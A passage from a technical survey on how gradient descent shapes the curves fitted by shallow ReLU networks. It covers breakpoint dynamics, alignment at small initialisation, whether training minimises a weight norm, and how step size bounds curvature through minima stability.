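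Adding a higher-order term to the potential z² has little effect on the curve because the weights barely move. If an output weight moves by 0.0001, z² is 10⁻⁸ and z⁴ is 10⁻¹⁶, so only the quadratic term matters. In experiments with 4,860 units, the potentials z², |z|³ + z² and z⁴ + z² led to nearly identical curves.

To make the potential matter, Liang and Montúfar multiply each parameter's movement by the number of units n before applying φ. The movements of the output weights are of order 1/n, so the rescaled values stay at a moderate size however wide the network is, and the whole shape of φ comes into play. For networks whose units compute |wx + b| instead of a ReLU, the limit minimises

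∫ D( g″(x) / (2p(x)), 0 ) p(x) dx.

With φ(z) = z² this is again squared curvature divided by p. With φ(z) = z² + z⁴, large curvatures have a much higher penalty. For constant p, a turn with g″/(2p) = 1 over a stretch of length 1 changes the slope by the same amount as a turn twice as sharp over half the length. The sharper turn has twice the penalty under z² and five times the penalty under z² + z⁴. Accordingly, the trained networks had mostly moderate curvature with z² + z⁴, and more very small and very large values with z². The initial distribution thus determines where bending has a high penalty, and a rescaled potential determines how the penalty grows with the amount of bending.

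Under gradient descent, if the weights barely move, the tangent kernel barely changes. With rescaled potentials, the weights still move very little, but φ″ evaluated at the rescaled movements changes during training, so the kernel changes too. The trained curve then no longer depends linearly on the outputs.

The theorem requires φ to include a sufficiently large quadratic part, although a smaller one was enough in the experiments. It doesn't cover ReLU units, because the argument that separates a curve's bending from its straight-line part works only for a quadratic penalty. It also doesn't cover Adam, which rescales gradients based on their history rather than on how far a parameter has moved. Because of the required quadratic part, a corner still has an infinite penalty in the limit, so none of these potentials can produce a linear spline with corners at the data points.

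## What happens when the breakpoints move during training?

In the adaptive regime, the breakpoints move, so training affects where the curve bends as well as how sharply. No known formula gives the final curve in this regime, whereas weighted roughness determines it in the lazy regime. But the equations for a single unit are simple and explain much of what happens.

### How one unit moves

Let eⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ be the error at data point j, which is positive where the curve is too high. Only the points on a unit's active side, where its ramp is not zero, affect its motion. They do so through two sums:

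S₀ = Σ eⱼ and S₁ = Σ eⱼxⱼ.

Under gradient flow, the unit's three parameters change at the rates

dw/dt = −vS₁, db/dt = −vS₀, dv/dt = −(wS₁ + bS₀).

Sahs and colleagues turn these into equations for the breakpoint β = −b/w and the product vw. This product is the slope change of a right-facing unit, and minus the slope change of a left-facing one:

dβ/dt = (v/w)(S₀ + βS₁)

d(vw)/dt = −(w² + v²)S₁ + w²βS₀.

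(They define the error as target minus prediction, but the equations hold only with the opposite sign, used here.)

Suppose a right-facing unit has a positive slope change and a breakpoint near zero, so that βS₁ is small. If the curve is too low on average on the unit's active side, S₀ is negative and the breakpoint moves left, which raises the whole ramp. If the curve is too high on average there, the breakpoint moves right, which lowers the ramp. Other units affect this one only by changing the errors.

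The second equation is easier to read in the form

d(vw)/dt = −w² Σ eⱼ(xⱼ − β) − v² Σ eⱼxⱼ.

The first term comes from the change in the output weight. It multiplies each error by the point's distance from the breakpoint, so errors far along the ramp count most. The second term comes from the change in the input weight, which moves the breakpoint as well.

### A quantity that training cannot change

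The rates for w, b and v are closely related. Multiplying the first by w and the second by b and adding them gives −v(wS₁ + bS₀), which is also v times the rate of v. The errors cancel, and it follows that

δ = v² − w² − b²

stays constant for each unit throughout gradient flow, whatever the data. Williams and colleagues use this quantity to tell the regimes apart.

Rescaling a unit changes δ but not the curve. If we multiply w and b by α and divide v by α, δ becomes v²/α² − α²(w² + b²). A large α makes δ very negative, and a small α makes it positive. Two networks can therefore start as the same function but learn in different regimes.

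Suppose a network for the four valley points starts close to zero, so the errors are −2, 0, 0 and −2. One of its units faces right, with its breakpoint at x = 1 and a slope change of 0.01. The unit is active only at the data point x = 1.5, so S₀ = −2 and S₁ = −3. The table shows three ways to split the same ramp between the weights. The last column gives the breakpoint's position when the slope change has doubled to 0.02, assuming the errors stay constant.

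| w, b, v | δ | Speed of breakpoint | Speed of slope change | Breakpoint after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.01 | −2.00 | −0.05 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | −0.01 | −5 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 0.01, −0.01, 1 | 1.00 | −500 | 3.00 | 0.17 |

In the first row, nearly all the movement is in the small output weight, so the slope changes and the breakpoint stays in place. In the last row, the movement is in w and b, which shifts the breakpoint and changes the slope together. Sahs and colleagues describe the slope changes as moving very little in the adaptive regime. That is true in absolute terms while the slope changes are tiny, but not relative to their size. In the last row, the slope change grows at 300 times its own size per unit of time.

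The regime depends on how much each unit has to change as well as on the sign of δ. If 10,000 units like the one in the last row share a slope change of 2 equally, each has to add only 0.0002, and its breakpoint moves from 1 to about 0.97. In general, according to Williams and colleagues, slope changes outpace breakpoints as the network gets wider, unless the network's formula divides the output by something that grows as fast as the number of units. Breakpoints travel far when each unit's slope change has to grow to many times its initial size, which happens when all the weights start very small.

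The standard scaling meets neither condition. Its output weights start much smaller than its hidden weights, so δ is negative for nearly every unit, and each unit contributes only a small part of the fit.

### Data points that attract breakpoints

As a breakpoint crosses a data point, that point becomes active or inactive, and the breakpoint's velocity jumps. Consider a right-facing unit near data point k. When its breakpoint is just to the right of xₖ, the velocity is v/w times

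R = Σ eⱼ(1 + xₖxⱼ), summed over the points to the right of xₖ.

When the breakpoint is just to the left, point k is active too and the sum becomes R + eₖ(1 + xₖ²). The breakpoint reverses direction at xₖ only if these two numbers have opposite signs. For that, the error at xₖ must have the opposite sign to R and be large enough to outweigh it. Williams and colleagues describe the condition in these terms. (The inequality printed in their lemma leaves out the requirement of opposite signs, but their derivation includes it.)

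Sahs and colleagues arrive at a similar picture from the loss. With everything but one breakpoint held fixed, the loss is a chain of parabolas that join at the data inputs. Where two parabolas meet, there are three possibilities:

- The loss falls towards the data point from both sides, and the point attracts the breakpoint.
- The loss falls away from the data point on both sides, and the point repels the breakpoint.
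- The loss slopes the same way on both sides, and the breakpoint passes through.

When a network with very small weights is trained on the three points (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1), the output bias b₀ learns first, because its gradient is not multiplied by a small weight. This lifts the curve to the average output, 0.7, and leaves errors of −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. For a right-facing unit with a positive slope change, S₀ + βS₁ is −0.3 − 0.27β if the breakpoint lies between 0 and 0.9, so the breakpoint moves left. If it lies between −0.9 and 0, the expression is 0.3 − 0.27β, so the breakpoint moves right. In both cases it moves towards the middle data point, where the data bend upwards. Left-facing units with positive slope changes do the same. Units with negative slope changes, whose corners would bend the curve downwards, move away from the middle point.

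Once every breakpoint with a sizeable slope change is at a data input, the curve is straight between neighboring data points. The only such curve that fits the data between the first and last points is the linear spline, which in this example is 0.1 + |x|. The data don't determine the slopes beyond those points.

Breakpoints don't have to gather at data points, though. In the valley example, the output bias settles at 1 and the errors are −1, 1, 1 and −1. For a right-facing unit with its breakpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, S₀ + βS₁ is −β. If the slope change is positive, the breakpoint moves towards x = 0, in the middle of the gap, and the data points at ±0.5 don't stop breakpoints that reach them. Breakpoints with negative slope changes move outwards and leave the range of the data. If the breakpoints stayed at zero and the network fitted the data, the result would be the single-corner curve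 2|x| − 1 instead of the linear spline. But the errors change as soon as the corner starts to grow, so the calculation gives only the breakpoints' initial direction.

Clusters can also break up later. Sahs and colleagues saw groups of breakpoints sit at a data point for some time, then suddenly move off together or split into two groups moving in opposite directions. They attribute this to data points changing type as the errors change. A cluster splits when the data point that attracted it starts to repel breakpoints, and moves off together when the point starts to let them pass. If this change happens at slightly different times for different units, the cluster spreads out.

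In one run, Sahs and colleagues fitted a network to data with three places where the curve had to bend. Breakpoints formed tight clusters near two of them. Those moving toward the third slowed down before they arrived, because the network already fitted the data there fairly well. Once the curve fitted the data at the two clusters, the largest remaining errors lay to either side, and the clusters spread out again. The trained curve can therefore be smoother than it was halfway through training.

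### Alignment before learning

Maennel and colleagues found earlier that when the initial weights are very small, breakpoints gather before the loss falls noticeably. They multiplied all the initial weights by a factor λ and studied what happens as λ goes to zero. Their analysis uses a network without a separate output bias.

With all weights of order λ, each unit contributes only order λ² to the curve. The curve is therefore almost zero and the errors are close to −yⱼ. As long as that holds, the pair (w, b) changes at the rate v × D, where

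D = Σ yⱼ(xⱼ, 1), summed over the unit's active points.

D depends only on which data points activate the unit. While that set stays the same, D is fixed and training only adds multiples of it to (w, b), so the part of (w, b) perpendicular to D stays the same size while the part along D grows exponentially. By the time the pair has grown a thousandfold, it points almost exactly along D. All units with the same active points and the same sign of v therefore end up pointing the same way.

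If the active set changes as the unit turns, D changes too, and the unit turns towards the new D if its output weight is positive or the new −D if it is negative. It settles when that direction activates exactly the points used to compute D. A breakpoint can also get stuck at a data point that attracts it from both sides. Few directions meet either condition, and Maennel and colleagues call them extremal vectors.

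For a network with one input, the direction of a unit's (w, b) determines its breakpoint and the side on which it is active. Alignment therefore means that breakpoints cluster, except that a unit can also align with w = 0, which makes it constant, with no breakpoint. Some units end up inactive at every training input, so they stop moving and contribute nothing there.

The aligned groups then grow at different speeds, each roughly as exp(|D|t). For very small λ, the group with the largest |D| becomes large while the others are still negligible. The loss therefore falls in stages, as it would if a small network were built one unit at a time. Maennel and colleagues conclude that, as λ goes to zero, the trained curve must be one of finitely many functions that depend only on the data. They argue the last steps informally, in what they call a "physicist's proof". For K data points on a line, these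 functions have at most 2K + 1 corners, however wide the network is.

Their experiments are consistent with the theory. In a network of 50 units trained on five points, the breakpoints gathered at the training points, except those of units that stayed very small. When the training points came from a W-shaped function with five straight pieces, the breakpoints gathered where the function turns, not at every data point, so the number of corners depended on the shape of the target rather than the amount of data.

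Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved the first stage for weights that are small but not infinitely small, provided λ is below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width. After a time proportional to ln(1/λ), while the weights are still small, almost every unit either points along an extremal vector or is inactive on all the data. The exceptions are units that start out pointing almost exactly the wrong way, which can take arbitrarily long to turn. The theorem also assumes that no unit starts with a negative δ, which prevents output weights from changing sign.

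### Why this is not a proof about total variation

Small initial weights do have one effect similar to that of weight decay. If all the weights start near zero, δ also starts near zero and stays there, so a unit that has grown large must have |v| ≈ √(w² + b²). This split minimises the unit's contribution to a weight penalty that includes the biases. Gradient flow therefore produces each ramp with nearly the smallest weights possible, even without a penalty.

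This balance does not determine which ramps the network ends up with. Even the curve with slope −21 through the five parabola points can be made of perfectly balanced units. To minimise total variation, training would also have to choose the right corners, and neither the conserved quantity nor the attraction of breakpoints guarantees that. Maennel and colleagues suggested that each stage of training might add only a small amount to the sum of |v|√(w² + b²), but they called this idea "very speculative".

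Some later work follows training to the end, but mostly for special data. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* surveys these results for regression and lists three settings: mutually orthogonal inputs, outputs generated by a single unit, and a set of three data points. The orthogonal case is of little use for curve fitting, because with one input and a bias, each data point corresponds to a vector (x, 1) in the plane, and at most two such vectors can be mutually orthogonal.

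### When alignment keeps the network from fitting the data

The set of three data points comes from Boursier and Flammarion, and the network fails to interpolate it. The points (−0.9, 1), (0, 0.1) and (0.9, 1) satisfy their conditions, and two ReLU units are enough to fit them. But if λ is below a fixed threshold, a network of any width ends up matching the least-squares line at the data inputs, with a value of 0.7 at all three. The loss stays at 0.27 however long training continues.

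Boursier and Flammarion divide training into three phases. In the first, every unit with a positive output weight and at least one active data point aligns with the same extremal vector. For these data that vector is (0, 2.1), so w becomes negligible compared with b, and the breakpoints move far outside the range of the data. In the second phase, these units grow together. They are active at all three points, so they can produce only a straight line across the range of the data, and this line rises to 0.7. In the third phase, the weights settle with the line at that height.

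The network cannot escape, because the only units still available bend the curve the wrong way. The errors are now −0.3, 0.6 and −0.3. An upward ramp starting at x = 0 would reduce the loss, but no positive unit still has its breakpoint there. The units with negative output weights are still small and could lower the curve in the middle. But if one of them starts a downward ramp between −0.9 and 0, the ramp is more than twice as deep at x = 0.9 as at x = 0. Since the curve is 0.6 too high at x = 0 and 0.3 too low at x = 0.9, the ramp would increase the loss, so gradient flow shrinks the unit.

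Adding units doesn't help, since they would all align in the same way. The result holds even in the limit of infinite width, where earlier theorems guarantee zero loss under certain technical conditions. Boursier and Flammarion point out that their example doesn't contradict those theorems, which assume a smooth activation function or infinite data, but it does show that these conditions matter. Their own theorem still holds if all three points shift slightly within certain ranges, and in experiments the same thing happened somewhat outside those ranges.

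Maennel and colleagues had already noted that if all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and all outputs are positive, infinitely small initial weights leave the network with effectively one unit. They expected realistic small weights to avoid this problem because the first phase would end before every unit had aligned. The later theorem shows that such weights may not always avoid it, since for some data the threshold for λ is not infinitely small and does not shrink as the network gets wider.

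The network fails this way only because it has no output bias. In the earlier example of attraction, which used the same three points, the output bias b₀ rose to 0.7 before the hidden units had time to align. The errors were then the same as in the trapped network, but the network still had positive units with breakpoints inside the data range, and the middle point attracted them.

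## Outside the lazy regime, does gradient descent minimise a norm at all?

Training from small weights keeps every unit balanced, but balance alone doesn't determine which curve the network fits. A stronger claim is that gradient descent from small weights, with no penalty in the loss, ends at the minimum-norm interpolant. For regression, this claim is provably true for some datasets and provably false for others.

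These theorems treat a bias as one more input weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. The norm is therefore half the sum of all squared weights, including the hidden biases, as in the penalty that Boursier and Flammarion studied. The networks have no output bias. A data point's input is a vector x, and a unit computes v(w·x)₊, where w·x is the dot product. The number of data points is n.

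### Orthogonal inputs

Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved the claim for data whose input vectors are orthogonal to one another. Orthogonality stops the data points from interfering, because an error at one point moves w along that point's vector without changing w·x at any other point.

The minimum-norm interpolant of such data has two active units, one that fits all the positive outputs and one that fits all the negative ones. If the input vectors have length 1, a single balanced unit that fits the outputs y₁, …, yₖ adds √(y₁² + … + yₖ²) to the norm, while k separate units add |y₁| + … + |yₖ|, which is more. But one unit can't fit both positive and negative outputs, because its output always has the sign of its output weight v.

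In the theorem, the hidden weights start as Gaussian random numbers scaled by a small factor λ. Each output weight v has a random sign and the same magnitude as its unit's hidden weight vector w. If λ is below a threshold, gradient flow reaches zero loss, and as λ goes to zero the final weights approach those of a minimum-norm interpolant. The outputs in the data must be non-zero, and the positive and negative ones must have different sums of squares, which is true of almost any data. A more demanding condition is that at least one unit with positive v must start active at every point with a positive output, and at least one with negative v at every point with a negative output.

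The units align while they are still tiny, as Maennel and colleagues described. One aligned group then grows until it fits all the outputs of one sign. The loss drops, then stalls near a saddle point, where the gradient almost vanishes, until the other group grows enough to fit the remaining outputs. Orthogonal data make the proof possible because units don't change direction once they have grown. With other data, they can turn and grow at the same time.

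Because the theorem requires orthogonality, it covers at most two points when the inputs lie on a line. Boursier and colleagues trained a 60-unit network on the pair (−0.5, −1) and (2, 1). The loss first fell after about 5,000 steps and left a second plateau after about 11,000. Although a straight line fits both points, the trained curve had two corners. The theory explains the corners, because the minimum-norm interpolant has slope 0.8 between the points and 0.4 beyond them. Its norm is about 1.34, compared with about 1.99 for the straight line.

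### Moderate widths miss the exact minimum

The condition on the initial units fails unless the network is enormous. If the inputs are orthogonal and the weights point in random directions, a unit has an even chance of being active at each point, independently of the other points, and an even chance of having a positive v. With 20 points with positive outputs, only about one unit in two million (2²¹) is active at all of them and has a positive v.

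Training doesn't fix this, because a unit that is inactive at a point gets no gradient from it, and since the data are orthogonal, the other points can't activate the unit there. So a unit can fit all the positive outputs only if it was active at all of those points from the start. Boursier and colleagues note that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient for reaching the minimum norm. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Boursier, Bowditch, Englert and Lazić that gradient flow misses the minimum with high probability at widths up to about 2ⁿ.

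Town and colleagues worked out where training ends. Their theorem covers widths from about log n to well below 2^(n/2), with balanced weights whose scale goes to zero. In that limit, training becomes a series of jumps. At each jump, one unit grows from near zero, fits every remaining point where it is active and has the right sign, and then stops changing. Between jumps, the small units grow exponentially, each at a rate set by the outputs it could still fit, and the first to reach a sizeable norm makes the next jump. A short algorithm predicts the order and times of the jumps from the initial weights, without any training.

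The learned norm is a sum over these units, where each unit contributes the square root of the sum of the squared outputs it fits. Suppose 64 points all have output 1. If a single unit fits them all, the norm is √64 = 8. If each new unit fits half of the remaining points, the units fit 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points, and the norm is about 17.9. If every point has its own unit, the norm is 64. At moderate widths, each new unit fits roughly half of the remaining points, because a typical unit is active at half of them. The contributions then shrink geometrically, so the norm stays within a constant factor of the minimum however many points there are.

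A separate theorem bounds the norm, but for a narrower range of widths than the theorem about the jumps. With high probability, the norm is at most

5(√n₊ + √n₋) × max |yⱼ|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative outputs. The logarithm of the width has to be much smaller than q^(1/8)/log q, where q is the smaller of these two numbers. When the outputs have similar sizes, the minimum norm also grows as √n, so the learned norm has the right order of growth.

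The bound doesn't depend on the width, but in experiments the learned norm did. Town and colleagues trained networks of various widths on 32 orthogonal points. With tiny initial weights, the norm fell towards the minimum as the width increased. This would be expected if wider networks are more likely to contain a unit that fits many points at once, but they have not proved the decrease. With PyTorch's default initialisation, the norm kept rising with width. This isn't surprising, because the default hidden weights alone contribute about H/3 to the initial sum of squares for H units, and training barely changes them in wide networks.

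The initial weights in these experiments are also far smaller than those used in ordinary training. To show the jumps clearly, Town and colleagues gave six units initial norms of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the first jump came after about 507,000 passes through the data.

### No function of the weights gives the exact answer

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, showed that training a single ReLU unit, which computes (w·x)₊, doesn't minimise any informative function of the weights in place of the norm. Suppose that whenever gradient flow reaches zero loss, its endpoint minimises some function R(w) among all the weights with zero loss. They prove that R must then be constant, except possibly at w = 0, so it can't explain why training reaches one nonzero solution rather than another.

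Their counterexample has three data points with three inputs each:

- (3, −1, 0) with output 16
- (4, 2, 0) with output 18
- (0, γ, γ) with output 0, where γ is a positive number.

The first two points force w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. The third requires only that w₂ + w₃ is not positive, so w₃ can be any number up to 1. The solution with the smallest norm has w₃ = 0. Gradient flow from w = 0 ends elsewhere, with w₃ at about −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5. (Vardi and Shamir treat the slope of the ReLU at zero as positive, because otherwise the unit would never move.)

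The endpoint depends on γ because of a detour. At w = 0, the first two points push the weights in the direction

16 × (3, −1, 0) + 18 × (4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0),

so w₂ rises at first, although it must end at −1. While w₂ + w₃ is positive, the unit's output at the third point is too high, and training lowers both w₂ and w₃ to correct it. The first two points later pull w₂ below zero, and the unit becomes inactive at the third point. No remaining gradient acts on w₃, so it stays at whatever negative value it has reached.

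The set of zero-loss weights is the same for every positive γ. If R described the bias of training, all the endpoints would minimise R over this set, so R would have the same value at each of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the endpoints, and multiplying the outputs by a positive constant stretches them. Linking the resulting equalities shows that R would have the same value at every non-zero point.

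When v also trains and the network has one hidden unit, Vardi and Shamir found that R must be constant over all balanced weights, so it can favour only balance. A rule for wider networks that also applied to one-unit networks therefore couldn't favour small norms or few active units in general.

This rules out an exact formula, but the learned norm is still close to the minimum. For γ = 5, it is less than 0.1% above. Vardi and Shamir also prove that if only w is trained in a single unit and gradient flow from zero reaches zero loss, the length of w is at most twice the minimum.

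Let w\* be any weights with zero loss. At each active point, the error in w·x either equals the difference between w·x and w\*·x or, where the target is zero, has the same sign as that difference. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent therefore never moves w farther from w\*. Since w starts at zero, its final distance from w\* is at most the length of w\*, so its own length is at most twice that.

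The counterexample doesn't carry over directly to curves, because with one input a unit's w has only two components, including the bias, and two points with positive outputs determine both. The result also doesn't rule out that gradient descent minimises a function that depends on the data as well as the weights, a possibility Vardi and Shamir suggest for further work.

### A measurable gap in high dimensions

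The three-point example is artificial, and typical data might behave better. Random vectors with many components are nearly orthogonal, which places them between the two cases above. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far gradient descent's solution is from the minimum-norm solution for such data in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. They studied one unit with v = 1, and a pair of units with v = 1 and v = −1. Only the hidden weights are trained, and they start small, with the units active at every data point.

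For d independent inputs with variance 1, the theorem requires d to be at least a large multiple of n². A single unit then fits all the positive outputs and becomes inactive at the points with negative outputs. With high probability, its distance from the minimum-norm solution is bounded above and below by terms of order √(n₋/d) times the typical size of an output. This gap is zero if all the outputs are positive. With a pair of units, the gap depends on n₋ for the positive unit and on n₊ for the negative unit, so at least one of them always fails to reach its minimum-norm solution.

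The cause resembles the detour in the three-point example. At the first step, the unit is active at every point, and each point with a negative target pushes w away from it. The unit then becomes inactive at that point, so no later step undoes the push. In the minimum-norm solution, the component of w produced by these pushes is just large enough to hold the unit's output at zero there.

Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close, which is true in absolute terms. But the length of the minimum-norm weights is of order √(n₊/d), and the gap between the solutions shrinks at the same rate as d grows. For a fixed mix of positive and negative outputs, the relative gap therefore doesn't shrink, so the learned norm again has the right order without being minimal.

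Part of this gap comes from the step size, because the leftover push is proportional to it. The theorem requires a step size of at least a fixed fraction of its upper limit, so the lower bound doesn't apply to gradient flow. The positive start also matters. In simulations with random starts, a positive example that began inactive stayed inactive, and the single unit never fitted it.

### Noise and weight decay lead to few straight pieces

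None of these results describes a wide network trained on many points along a line. Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021) cover that case in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks*, but they change the algorithm and identify only the shape of the final curve, not its norm.

Their algorithm is noisy stochastic gradient descent. Each step uses one randomly chosen data point, applies weight decay to all the parameters, biases included, and adds a little Gaussian noise to each of them. The network's output is the average over its units instead of the sum. As the width grows and the step size goes to zero, the units behave like a cloud of particles with a density ρ over the possible values of (v, w, b). The cloud moves so as to reduce the free energy

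½ × mean squared error + (λ/2) × average of (v² + w² + b²) − T × entropy.

Here λ is the strength of weight decay and the temperature T measures the noise. Noise spreads the cloud out, which increases the entropy. The free energy has a unique minimiser, and the cloud converges to it from almost any start, so the initial weights, which matter so much in the lazy regime, have no effect on the result.

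At the minimiser, the density of units at (v, w, b) is proportional to exp(−Ψ/T), where

Ψ = (1/n) Σ eⱼv(wxⱼ + b)₊ + (λ/2)(v² + w² + b²)

and eⱼ is the remaining error at point j. So Ψ is the energy of one unit, given the errors that all the units together leave behind. When T is small, nearly all the units have values of (v, w, b) with low energy.

Only units with breakpoints at x, where b = −wx, bend the curve at x. For the right-facing ones, the energy is

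Ψ = G(x)vw + (λ/2)(v² + (1 + x²)w²), where G(x) = (1/n) Σ eⱼ(xⱼ − x) and the sum runs over the points xⱼ to the right of x.

G(x) is the rate at which the loss changes as the slope change at x increases. If |G(x)| is less than λ√(1 + x²), the energy rises in every direction from v = w = 0. As T goes to zero, the units with breakpoints at x then shrink to nothing, leaving the curve straight there. If |G(x)| is larger, the energy falls without limit as the weights grow, and the density would concentrate at enormous weights. Shevchenko and colleagues prove that the total length of the regions where this happens goes to zero.

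Corners can therefore remain only where the benefit of bending reaches its penalty. The factor √(1 + x²) appears here, as it does in Boursier and Flammarion's penalty, because weight decay acts on the biases.

Between neighbouring data points, G is a straight line in x, so comparing G(x)² with λ²(1 + x²) means finding the sign of a quadratic. A quadratic can allow corners on one stretch inside the gap or on two stretches that reach its ends. As the noise vanishes, these stretches shrink to points. Left-facing units have a separate quadratic. Together, the two quadratics allow at most three corners per gap, and three only if two are at the data points and one is in between. The number of corners therefore depends on the number of data points, not on the width. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* extends the argument to several inputs.

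In this theory, corners can also form between data points, whereas Williams and colleagues expected them to gather at the data points. Shevchenko and colleagues give the example of the points (−10, 2) and (10, 2). The curve 0.2|x| fits both with a corner at x = 0, and its free energy without noise is 0.4λ. (The paper gives 0.2λ because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) When λ is at most 1, any curve that is straight between the points has a free energy of at least 1.5λ, so the minimiser must have a corner strictly between them. The example requires a network with no output bias, because with a free b₀ the flat line at height 2 would have no penalty.

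A network of 500 units trained on these two points also approached 0.2|x|, even without noise or weight decay. In another run without either, a network of 1,000 units produced two corners on data that needed only one. Shevchenko and colleagues suggest that the corners between data points may come from weight decay on the biases, but these runs show that such corners can appear without weight decay.

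On another data set, the curve bent more sharply when less noise was added. At T = 0.005 it was still rather smooth, at T = 0.0001 it had sharp corners except for one softer bend, and with no added noise it was piecewise linear. The curves looked identical for networks with 500 to 5,000 units and for different random starts.

The theorem takes its limits in a fixed order: first infinite width and tiny steps, then infinite training time, then vanishing noise. The bound on the difference between a finite network and the cloud grows exponentially with training time, and the cloud may take exponentially long to settle when T is small. The experiments suggest that convergence is much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular network.

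The free energy also includes a weight decay penalty. The theorem allows λ to go to zero, but only slowly compared with T, so the penalty still determines which of the curves that fit the data is selected. Shevchenko and colleagues expect the final curve to minimise the ordinary penalised loss as the noise vanishes, but they don't prove it. Even if it does, the norm comes from the explicit penalty, not from gradient descent itself.

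### Noise in the outputs

Noise in the target outputs can also create a penalty that the loss doesn't contain. Blanc, Gupta, Valiant and Valiant (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent that adds fresh random noise to the targets at every step. Shevchenko and colleagues describe their main result as follows: once the loss is close to zero, training slowly reduces the sum, over the data points, of the squared length of the gradient of f(xⱼ) with respect to the parameters. The noise keeps the parameters moving even when the network fits the true targets, and they drift towards values where small changes in them affect the outputs less.

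For one right-facing unit, this sum is

w² Σ (xⱼ − β)² + v² Σ (xⱼ² + 1), over its active points.

Rescaling v against w, as in the argument for weight decay, reduces the penalty on a unit to the unit's absolute slope change times a factor that depends on β and the data. Label noise therefore penalises a weighted total variation of the slope. Vardi and Shamir's theorem doesn't exclude this penalty, because the penalty depends on the data.

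In Shevchenko and colleagues' summary, a network with a skip connection ends at a piecewise linear curve that fits the data with the fewest corners. On the four valley points, the penalty is about 14.4 for the linear spline, which has two corners, and about 26.8 for the single-corner curve. The single-corner curve has the larger penalty because a corner in the middle needs a unit that is active at two points instead of one. Label noise would thus favour the curve with more corners, which suggests a weaker reading of the result. Both curves are convex, so the comparison is compatible with a preference for few changes between convex and concave.

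### Which version of the claim survives

The table compares the assumptions and conclusions of the theorems.

| Source | Data | Width | Start | Algorithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boursier and colleagues | Orthogonal inputs | Exponential in n for random starts | Balanced, scale going to zero | Gradient flow | Exact minimum norm |
| Town and colleagues | Orthogonal inputs | At least about log n, with a logarithm far below q^(1/8)/log q, where q is the smaller of n₊ and n₋ | Balanced, scale going to zero | Gradient flow | Norm of the right order |
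| Vardi and Shamir | Counterexample with three points | One unit | Zero | Gradient flow | No exact function of the weights, but a length at most twice the minimum |
| Lai and colleagues | Random, with dimension far above n² | One or two units | Small, active at every point | Gradient descent with a moderate step size | A gap with matching upper and lower bounds |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | Any points on a line | Infinite limit | Almost any | Noisy stochastic gradient descent with weight decay | At most three corners per gap |

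Gradient descent does not, in general, minimise the norm exactly. It does so for orthogonal data if the network starts with the right units, but it fails to for simple data with a single unit. Approximate minimisation has better support, since the learned norm stays within a constant factor of the minimum in several of these settings. But the proofs for networks with many units require orthogonal inputs, so they cover at most two points when the data lie on a line.

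For fitting a curve through many points, the best-supported claim is that training produces few straight pieces, and even this needs noise, weight decay and very large width. The claim rules out the natural cubic spline, but it is much weaker than minimising total variation. Both the linear spline and the single-corner curve through the valley points satisfy it. The limit of three corners per gap would even allow the curve with slope −21 through the five parabola points, which has four times the minimum total variation.

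## Does a larger step size force a smoother curve?

Many of the results so far describe gradient flow, but real training takes steps of finite size. With large steps, gradient descent cannot settle at some minima of the loss, even if it starts right next to them. For networks with one input, this rules out curves that bend too sharply in the middle of the data, whatever the initial weights.

### When gradient descent can stay at a minimum

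Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½λz², where z is the signed distance from the minimum along some direction. The gradient is λz, so a step of size η turns z into (1 − ηλ)z. If λ = 10, a step size of 0.15 multiplies z by −0.5, and the parameter overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. A step size of 0.25 multiplies z by −1.5, so each overshoot is larger than the one before. The distance stays bounded only if |1 − ηλ| is at most 1, which means λ is at most 2/η.

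With many parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, replaces λ. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along perpendicular directions, and the same calculation applies to each direction separately. A minimum is therefore stable for step size η only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is at most 2/η. Almost any small displacement from the minimum has a component along the direction of greatest curvature, and if the sharpness exceeds 2/η, that component grows with every step.

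The step sizes in this section refer to the average loss

L = (1/2n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)²

over n data points. For the summed loss used earlier, the equivalent step sizes are n times smaller.

### From the sharpness of the loss to the bends in the curve

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, connected the sharpness to the shape of the curve. If a network fits the data exactly and none of its breakpoints lies on a data point, then

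sharpness ≥ 1 + 2 ∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx,

where g is a weight that depends only on the data inputs. A stable minimum has a sharpness of at most 2/η, so its curve must satisfy

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½.

The left side is a weighted total variation of the slope. The bound also holds for stochastic gradient descent, because its average path near a minimum follows the same linear rule as gradient descent.

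The proof uses only the gradients of the network's outputs f(xⱼ) with respect to the parameters, because the Hessian depends on nothing else when every error is zero. The sharpness is then at least the squared length of the average gradient over the data. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length, because raising it by some amount raises every output by the same amount.

Now take a hidden unit with its breakpoint at β. Let p be the fraction of data points at which it is active and m the average input among them. The unit contributes

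p² [ v²(1 + m²) + w²(m − β)² ],

which is at least 2p² |v||w| |m − β| √(1 + m²). The absolute slope change |v||w| appears for the same reason as under weight decay. Rescaling v against w changes the sharpness but not the curve, and the inequality holds even for the flattest choice. A curve that violates the bound is therefore unstable however the network represents it.

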